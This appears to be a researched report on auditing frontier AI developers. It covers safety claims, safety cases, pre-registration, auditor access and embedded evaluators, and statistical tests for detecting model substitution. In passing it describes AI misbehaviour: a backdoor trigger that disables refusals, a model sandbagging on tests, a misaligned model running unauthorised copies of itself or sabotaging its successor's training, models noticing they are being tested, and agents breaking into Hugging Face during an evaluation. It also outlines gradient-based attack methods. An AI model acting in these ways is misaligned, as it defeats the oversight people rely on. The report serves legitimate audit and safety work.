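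These findings depend on HELM's AI graders and on a set of models that often share a developer. Removing the copyright items reduced but did not eliminate the advantage of using more than one tendency. A developer who uses HarmBench to support the 1-in-1,000 claim should at least report the three types separately.

Tests often lack ecological validity because they are too short. According to *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in mental health conversations, refusal tests usually consist of single messages and miss more realistic situations that depend on context. A person in distress might reveal a danger over twenty messages that would each look harmless alone. A chatbot could pass every single-message test and still handle that conversation badly. Anthropic's card carefully limits its statement to "single-turn" requests.

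Using real conversations to check a safety claim helps only if the selection suits the claim. OpenAI based its statement about Astra on challenging requests from real use and from people trying to break the model. This sample is good for comparing how two models handle difficult requests, but it cannot show how often ordinary users receive harmful answers, because OpenAI chose the requests for their difficulty.

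### Four ways a true finding can mislead

A valid test of one system can still give a false impression of the company behind it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which an auditor treats one part of a company's operations as enough to judge the whole. They describe four versions of this error.

**Portfolio blindness** occurs when an auditor examines a company's most visible or best-behaved system and overlooks the others, which may include research models, versions for particular customers and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. For instance, a correct claim about how often Fable 5 gives harmful answers would not cover Mythos 5, its less restricted counterpart.

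**Configuration drift**, the cause of the Claude Code complaints, makes a result outdated. A result can also be wrong for the live product on the day of the audit if the developer provides a test version with different settings. Reading the system prompt is not enough to catch such a mismatch. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers on system prompts and found conflicting claims about how reliably they control a model. An auditor who notices a new line therefore has to rerun the tests to learn what it does.

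**Components that are safe on their own can be unsafe when combined.** *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical mental health chatbot at a company. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." The system retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights from a database, and a separate AI service concludes from them that this is a crisis. The chatbot's language model then writes a suitable response to a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report on somebody who was briefly stressed. Testing the language model alone would not reveal the problem, because its response was appropriate for the crisis reported to it.

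*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) attributes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, mainly to failures of integration. Boeing had updated the control software without adequate review, and pilots had not been trained to handle the resulting errors. Aviation regulators require dedicated audits of how parts work together, but AI has no equivalent. The paper cites a finding that more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. Davis and colleagues found 58 documents on auditing integration in AI, nearly two-thirds of which proposed a method without applying an existing one.

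Conversely, testing a model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did in its jailbreak tests of Astra, can overstate the danger of the product.

**Mismatched security boundaries** arise when a company protects its public product well but its internal systems poorly. Suppose the chatbot meets the threshold of 1 in 1,000 because its filters catch most harmful answers. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters, so the measured rate no longer applies. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have had research-related secrets stolen.

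Better wording can prevent some of these mistakes. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to list what the auditor left out and why, and to state the assumptions needed to treat the examined part as representative of the whole company. The report on the chatbot might add that the auditor did not test the versions sold to governments or the security of the weights.

### Safety cases

A safety case connects individual claims to a larger conclusion. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the standard definition is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The method comes from safety-critical engineering, and industries including carmaking and healthcare use it. The argument usually takes the form of a tree. For the imaginary chatbot, part of it might look like this:

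- **Main claim:** The public chatbot does not give criminals meaningful help with cyberattacks.
  - **Single requests rarely succeed.** Evidence: the test with a threshold of 1 in 1,000.
  - **People who keep trying lose their accounts before they succeed.** Evidence: a trial in which hired attackers tried to get past the monitoring.
  - **Nobody can run the model without its filters.** Evidence: a security audit of the company's servers.

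The tree makes it easier to see what each piece of evidence supports. If the monitoring takes 700 attempts to catch an attacker, the second branch fails and so does the main claim, even though the rate for single requests is unchanged. The developer can then fix that branch without changing the others.

A well-organized argument tree can still omit an important branch or rest on a weak test, so an auditor has to question the argument as well as the evidence. The tree also covers only the system in the main claim. Brundage and colleagues would like a similar framework for an entire company, but say that researchers still need to develop it.

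### Pre-registration

Pre-registration means publishing the plan for a test before running it. Without a published plan, a developer can make choices after seeing the results, sometimes without realising how much those choices matter. Suppose a test of 10,000 requests produces nine harmful answers and 2,000 garbled ones. If the developer counts the garbled answers as harmless, the rate is 0.9 per 1,000 and the chatbot passes. If the developer excludes them, the rate is 9 in 8,000, or about 1.1 per 1,000, and the chatbot fails.

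*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) provides a template that requires researchers to set such rules in advance and disclose their pilot tests. A researcher who tried fifteen wordings of a prompt may have had good reasons, but may also have kept the one that gave the desired result. For AI evaluations in general, Reuel and colleagues recommend registering the decision criteria and permitted deviations, and checking the test items and scoring code before the run.

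A dishonest developer could run the test privately, wait for a good result and only then register the plan. One remedy is to register a test for models that do not yet exist. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes such an experiment. The researchers first tried their method on 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, they registered the data, 11 configurations, the exclusion rules and the criteria for which future models would qualify. They then tested the six qualifying models that companies released afterwards, so nobody could have chosen the plan to suit those models' results.

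### Reporting standards

A reporting standard is a checklist of what a developer should disclose about a test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for tests of whether models could help people make chemical or biological weapons, written after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria in six groups: relevance to a threat, test construction and grading, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, the model's performance, a human or other baseline, and interpretation. A report earns one point, half a point or none on each criterion.

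Several criteria match elements of the chatbot claim, including the exact model version, the active safeguards and the grader's agreement with people. Others concern what the results would mean. In one sample wording, the developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level laboratory skills, and that a score of 60% or more would require further testing. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report.

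*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to three earlier reports, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were chosen because they were among the most detailed available. None of them included an example question or specified what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong.

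OpenAI left out a limitation of one o3 test, and the omission hid a real change from the older o1. The test used virology problems with one correct choice per question, and both models scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later required models to identify every correct choice. In this harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, but not that it might be too easy to show a difference between the models.

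McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM grades the report, not the test or the model. A developer could describe a badly flawed test in full and earn every point. The standard is useful because outside experts would then have enough information to find the flaws.

### The risk of counting only what is easy to count

Critics can object that precise claims draw attention to whatever is easy to measure. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors can easily end up examining what is most legible instead of what is most risky. They also cite Goodhart's law: once a measure becomes a target, people tend to pursue it at the expense of its purpose. A developer judged on the rate of 1 in 1,000 might work hard on common types of harmful request and neglect a rare type that could lead to thousands of deaths.

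Some important judgements can't be expressed as rates. For example, no practical experiment could measure how often a model causes a catastrophe. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

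Anthropic could still make such a judgement open to challenge by listing the observations that would move its estimate to "moderate", which an auditor could then look for. STREAM's criterion on proving a conclusion wrong takes the same approach and does not require every condition to be numerical.

Some risks cannot be measured yet. *Measure*, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidance on managing AI risks, advises organisations to document which risks they will not measure and why, along with any measures they considered but did not use. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors keep doing loosely structured attack tests, which can reveal failures that nobody thought to count, and be free to widen an audit when they find such a failure.

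These remedies are only partial, because a company can list a neglected risk and continue to neglect it. But vague statements don't prevent neglect either, and they make it harder to notice. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a useful caution, in a passage about the model's alignment, that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". With a precise claim, readers at least know which settings the developer tested.

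## What auditors are allowed to see

To test even a precisely worded claim, an auditor needs access to the system and to the records behind the claim. Until recently, developers gave outsiders little access to either. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. The terms differ considerably in what the evaluators may see and what they may tell the public.

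### What each kind of access reveals

Black-box access is enough to find common failures. If a chatbot gives harmful answers to 1 in 50 dangerous requests, a few hundred requests will almost certainly reveal the problem.

Black-box testing can miss rare failures. Suppose someone has tampered with the training data so that the model stops refusing whenever a request contains a particular sequence of five words. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ such sequences, so testers have practically no chance of guessing the right one. Casper and colleagues described other weaknesses of black-box testing in their 2024 paper on levels of access. It does not let auditors study the parts of a system separately, it can mislead them when a model gives the right answers for the wrong reasons, and it offers little guidance on how to fix a failure.

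Grey-box access can help with rare failures if it includes the probabilities of possible next words. An auditor can multiply these to find the probability of a whole phrase, with each word's probability calculated from the words before it:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting its reply to a request for a bomb recipe with "Sure, here is how". A black-box tester would have to send the request an average of 10,000 times to see this once, while a grey-box tester can calculate the probability directly.

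Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is a form of output, but companies often hide the raw text, so outsiders need special permission to read it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how several outside groups read GPT-5's raw reasoning before release. They could then look for cases where the model deliberately underperformed on a test, which its answers alone might not have revealed. Groups working on cybersecurity and biology also tested versions without the usual safeguards to measure the model's underlying capabilities.

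White-box access lets an auditor search for failures systematically. With the weights, the auditor can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would affect the probability of a harmful answer. An attack program uses the gradients to pick a promising change, applies it and repeats the calculation until the model gives the harmful answer or time runs out. The auditor can also study the model's internal activity, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, to see what someone who stole the weights could get it to do.

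These experiments can take more computing power and expertise than an auditor has. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and cybersecurity. It then asked outsiders to review its methods and results, because few groups outside the major AI companies could have run the experiments. The reviewers' comments led OpenAI to change the procedure, and it published its reasons for rejecting other suggestions, but the reviewers still had to rely on OpenAI to run the tests.

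When a model's weights are public, outsiders can run white-box tests without the developer's permission. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has listed 15 reports on models' ability to act autonomously and says AI companies took part in 12 of them. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, which anyone can download. But downloading a model doesn't give auditors access to the developer's records or staff.

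An auditor needs outside-the-box access to learn facts that no examination of the weights would settle, such as whether the company ran a safety test five times and reported the best result. Casper and colleagues argued that rigorous audits need both white-box and outside-the-box access, and that technical, physical and legal safeguards could keep the risk of leaks low.

More recent arguments place more emphasis on the company around the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects to the common practice of giving outsiders only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, points out that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. During that time, a misaligned model could run unauthorised copies of itself or sabotage the training of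 its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. In addition, models can increasingly tell when somebody is testing them.

Apollo's main example is a July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform during a cybersecurity evaluation. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

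### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion with very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference visible. At the lower levels, an auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, the auditor assumes less and examines more of the company.

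| Level | Basis for the conclusion | What the auditor cannot rule out | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Tests of a particular system, with heavy reliance on company information | Missing or false information, and risks elsewhere in the company | The peak of existing practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on company statements and a broader look at company-wide risks | Deliberate deception | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
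| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and wider coverage of systems, processes and risks | Some forms of significant deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to exclude any deception that would materially change the conclusion | Minor deception | Not yet feasible |

An AAL-1 auditor of the imaginary chatbot from the previous section might conclude that the version the company supplied gave harmful answers to fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests, but might not notice if that version had been specially prepared. An AAL-2 auditor could compare the result with internal test records, interview the engineers and ask whether employees use a version with fewer safeguards. The company might still fool this auditor if its staff coordinated their answers and withheld records. An AAL-4 auditor would have enough evidence to say that the company had not hidden a less safe system that would change the conclusion.

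Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of frontier AI, meaning models no more than about a year behind the best. They want the leading companies to pilot AAL-3 and later AAL-4 methods, with philanthropists, governments and the companies funding the research.

Giving auditors more access increases security risks, so Brundage and colleagues also suggest ways to limit who sees what. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Alternatively, an AI system could summarise material that the company will not share directly, although the auditor would then also have to trust the summaries.

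### From confidential pilots to embedded evaluators

METR's first tests with AI companies, on GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, show how little early evaluators could disclose. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. METR asked people not to describe the work as an audit.

By late 2025, outside testers regularly published reports, but only with permission. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2025 description of external testing that it reviewed and approved testers' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contract extracts it released require written approval before "any publication or disclosure" and define the agreement's terms as confidential, so a tester bound by them could not freely explain the restrictions to readers. An accuracy review can catch mistakes, but it also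 lets a company press for gentler conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want companies to be able to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the findings.

Access to records grew at about the same time. When METR reviewed a 2025 risk report by Anthropic, it received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. In a review of the next report's section on automated research, published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR judged that the survey's sample size, questions and framing made it weak evidence about the overall risk.

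Also in May, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally and how quickly that AI was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and then wrote the public report after the companies had approved what non-public information it could disclose. METR designed the exercise to assess companies at regular intervals, whether or not they had just released a model, so it would cover a dangerous internal model even if the company never planned to sell it.

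After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published October 15, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR and compared the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team of six received company equipment, workspace and use of internal tools. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

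A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would examine its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. They are Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out their terms in some detail.

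| Arrangement | Scope | Access | Publication, redaction and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Risks across several companies, including internal use | Best internal models, their raw reasoning and selected company information | Companies approved the release of non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | Employee-like access for six people | No company veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
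| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls during training, tests and internal use | Six people for four months, within set rules | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays; Apollo can explain its limits |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions and delays; no published results on internal-only models |

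Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that Anthropic could not block METR's conclusions. But a company that can remove the supporting evidence still has considerable influence over how convincing a report is.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce's staff can from early December study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish results about any such model. If the internal model deceived its users far more often than the public one, readers of the report would not learn this from the results. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, to which Transluce can also take disputes. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access during the pilot. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

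Critics have focused on how far these pilots fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work.

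Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could deter an employee who wants to report a problem quietly. Von Arx also pointed out that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and an evaluator who does not know about a problem cannot request the documents that describe it.

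OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge, but he welcomes them as useful work by credible organisations that OpenAI let in without being forced to.

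Of these arrangements, Transluce's pilot seems closest to AAL-1. It examines one part of OpenAI's safety work, using material OpenAI selects. Apollo's goes further because it covers training and internal use as well as testing. The Frontier Risk Report has the company-wide scope of AAL-2, though METR depended heavily on information from the participants. METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2, since METR's staff can compare what the company tells them with internal tools and data. None approaches AAL-3, because the companies still control much of what evaluators can examine.

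### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published the results of its most detailed study of an AI company so far, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The study had begun two months before Anthropic announced the employee-like access. If AI systems can improve their successors with less and less human help, their abilities could grow faster than safety measures can adapt. Outsiders have trouble measuring such a speedup because companies use their best models internally before anyone else sees them.

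According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff on the work between mid-August and late October, or roughly half a year of one person's time, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

METR saw information that companies rarely share. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each area, and test scores for unreleased models. Anthropic also shared its analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work and its forecasts for a future model. METR could read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report.

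METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers "well-specified tasks", meaning tasks with clear instructions and a clear measure of success. METR was quite uncertain about the estimate, and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

The most important public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many tests into a single score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, the score rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

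That interval does not include all the uncertainty. When METR made other reasonable choices about how to analyse the data, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models may be less tuned to do well on tests than its competitors' models.

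Scores for unreleased models make it much less plausible that progress jumped once, with the release of Claude Mythos, but otherwise continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue this. Adding the newest of the unreleased models also raised the estimate from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had published earlier, to about 1.9.

METR then estimated how much of the extra speed came from AI, since a company can also speed up by hiring people or buying more chips. It guessed that AI accounted for most of it, perhaps around 80%, though it thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The 80% figure is a judgement and, unlike the test scores, has no confidence interval.

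A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers what the speed-up means for safety. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a personal article that Mowshowitz quotes. She concluded from the report and Anthropic's safety policy that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

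### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions". Anthropic was entitled to redact any non-public information in the report. According to Mowshowitz, the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop research from accelerating further. Readers can see that METR found no bottleneck likely to prevent this, but not how it reached that conclusion.

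Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In its October announcement, Anthropic had given broader reasons for secrecy: some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

The concern about other developers combines safety with self-interest. If rapid progress is dangerous, publishing methods for faster research would increase the danger. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that, while METR was carrying out its assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the whole industry to slow down. Secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and a reader who cannot see the missing evidence cannot judge how much each motive mattered.

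METR negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. The report includes a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR says that this table and the notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect.

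### Transparency or a change in whom to trust

METR's access brought new information to the public. Anthropic's public risk report in August had described a significant speed-up in research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version also contained the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

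Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement may have been accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. Readers of the public report could not have discovered this, and an evaluator with access only to the model would not have either.

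For METR's main conclusions, however, readers mostly have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. They can examine the AECI estimate in some detail, because METR published an interval, a range of alternative results and a lower figure that complicates the estimate's interpretation. They can examine the 80% estimate and the finding about bottlenecks much less closely. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. This may well be true, but other researchers cannot check it.

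The exchange is still useful because METR had no product to defend and disagreed with Anthropic about both the February risk report and the early warning threshold. (Whether evaluators who depend on a company for access can remain independent is a separate problem.) But trusting an auditor means trusting its judgment as well as its honesty. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations", and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it, so two honest evaluators could have reached different conclusions from the same files.

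AI audits are only partly comparable to financial audits. Accountants work from detailed shared rules about what counts as revenue or debt, so an outsider has some idea of what an auditor's opinion means. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that research on loss of control over AI has no such basis. Companies seldom make structured claims about this risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and researchers have not settled on methods for measuring it. Cotra fears that the field cannot develop standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement, because other researchers need to see the evidence to find mistakes in how people interpret it.

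Companies could reduce the problem without publishing everything by giving the complete report to more people who can challenge it. Brundage and colleagues suggest boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators, and Transluce's agreement already provides for a board committee. After METR's report appeared, Mowshowitz endorsed a proposal that the US Congress subpoena the missing material from Anthropic. A second evaluator could also analyse the same private data without seeing METR's conclusions, which would show how much the result depends on who interprets the data.

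Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of the Anthropic arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. An evaluator could, for instance, publish its analysis code with invented data, so that others could check the method for errors while the real figures stayed private.

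## Testing whether the audited model is the one in use

*Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model a company serves may not be the one described in its compliance documents. Model substitution means serving a different model from the one the provider named, tested or charged for.

The most obvious reason for a provider to replace the advertised model is to save money. It can answer with a smaller model, or with a quantised copy, whose weights are rounded to take up less memory. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, and gateways such as OpenRouter pass requests on to dozens of these companies. Each provider's service for a particular model is called an endpoint.

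Substitution can also happen by accident. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. The bugs went unnoticed for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Simple checks do not reliably show which model a service is running. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked open models to identify themselves. The models gave at most their family and developer, and a system prompt could usually make them claim to be something else. Standard test scores barely changed when a model was compressed by quantisation. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test, and its quantised copy scored 77.8%. Comparing answers word for word was too strict, because even with deliberate randomness turned off, commercial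 services never exactly reproduced a local copy's answers to 100 prompts.

### How a two-sample test works

A two-sample test allows for this variation. It compares many answers from the live service with many from a reference, meaning a copy of the model that the auditor trusts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a version that later researchers often use as a baseline. It has five steps:

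1. Choose a set of prompts, a maximum answer length and a temperature.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from the reference.
3. Send the same prompts to the live service, with the same settings, and collect as many answers.
4. Measure the distance between the two sets of answers.
5. Estimate how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

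MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two answers from the reference P, q and q′ are two answers from the service Q, k measures the similarity of two answers, and E is the average. The formula adds the average similarity within each set of answers, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If both sets come from the same model, answers should be as similar between the sets as within them, so the result should be close to zero.

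Suppose a prompt asks for a colour. The reference replies "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20%, while the service gives each answer half the time. Let k be 1 when two answers match and 0 when they differ. Two reference answers match with probability 0.68, two service answers match with probability 0.50, and a reference answer matches a service answer with probability 0.50. The MMD is therefore 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18.

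Long answers almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues lined up pairs of answers to the same prompt and counted the positions where both answers had the same token or character. This crude measure detected changes with fewer samples than the alternatives they tried.

Samples from identical models differ a little by chance. To find out how much, the auditor can use a permutation test, which means pooling all the answers, repeatedly dividing them at random into two new groups and recalculating the MMD each time. If only 4 of 1,000 random divisions produce a distance as large as the original, the p-value is 0.004. An auditor who had set a limit of 0.01 would conclude that the service differs from the reference. With that limit, about 1 in 100 services that run the reference model would fail the test.

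### The first audit of commercial services

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on five open models they had modified themselves. They used 25 prompts, ten answers per prompt from each source and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The test's median power, the probability of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% against quantisation and watermarking (hidden patterns that mark text as machine-written). The test was much weaker at detecting mild rounding, from full-precision to 16-bit weights.

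It also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, even though the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia. An auditor may therefore be able to detect a change without first having to guess which subject it concerns.

The researchers then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies in summer 2024, using the weights Meta had published for four Llama models as the reference. They flagged 11 endpoints, counting an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than $1. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers that passed every test.

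A failed test does not mean the service is worse. On a set of programming problems, the MMD between two services was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy.

### When changed behaviour looks like lost ability

Auditors who have saved a service's earlier answers can also compare them with its current ones. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks. One task was to say whether a number was prime, with an instruction to think step by step. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March but 2.4% in June.

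The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found a flaw in this comparison, which they describe in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published by AI as Normal Technology. Every number in the test was prime. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite" (not prime). Always answering "prime" scores 100% on such a test and always answering "composite" scores zero, but either strategy would score 50% on an equal mix of primes and composites. GPT-3.5 appeared to improve because its guesses had switched in the opposite direction.

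Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that the study contained no evidence of lost capability, although the models responded differently to certain prompts. That change could have broken software that relied on the old answers. A two-sample test on the same prompts would probably also have detected the change, but it would not have shown whether GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics. To find that out, researchers needed to test composite numbers as well as primes and to word the question in several ways.

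They also needed to know how much answers vary when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues measured this and found that answers from the same version disagreed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. The same paper describes a more worrying result from Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one API model name and found in 2026 that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed over two months.

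### Cheaper ways to notice a change

Full two-sample tests are expensive to run every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send only the letter "x" and request a single token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. They repeat this several times in each period and calculate

S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later periods, and n is the number of tokens. A permutation test then gives the p-value. The prompt hardly matters, because most changes to a model affect all of its weights, and so its response to any input. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

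Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter returned log probabilities, so the group developed a second method that needs only text. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the most likely token. But on some inputs, two tokens are almost equally likely, and tiny variations in the computation can change which one the model chooses. Even a small change to the model can make one token clearly more likely, so the other reply stops appearing.

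The researchers find these inputs by sending short random prompts three times each and keeping those that produce different replies. For each input, they save 50 replies as a reference and later collect three new ones. An unchanged model with two evenly tied replies would give three identical replies a quarter of the time, so they combine results from five inputs.

The table compares the cost of a year of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. The last column gives the probability that a method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last row comes from a later experiment on a larger set of models, so its comparison with the other rows is approximate.

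| Method | What the auditor compares | Cost per year | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD test | Answers of up to 50 tokens | $146 | 0.670 |
| Algebra questions | Share of correct answers | $332 | 0.878 |
| Log probability tracking | Probabilities for one token | $0.14 | 0.915 |
| Tied inputs | One token of text | $2.20 | 0.90 |

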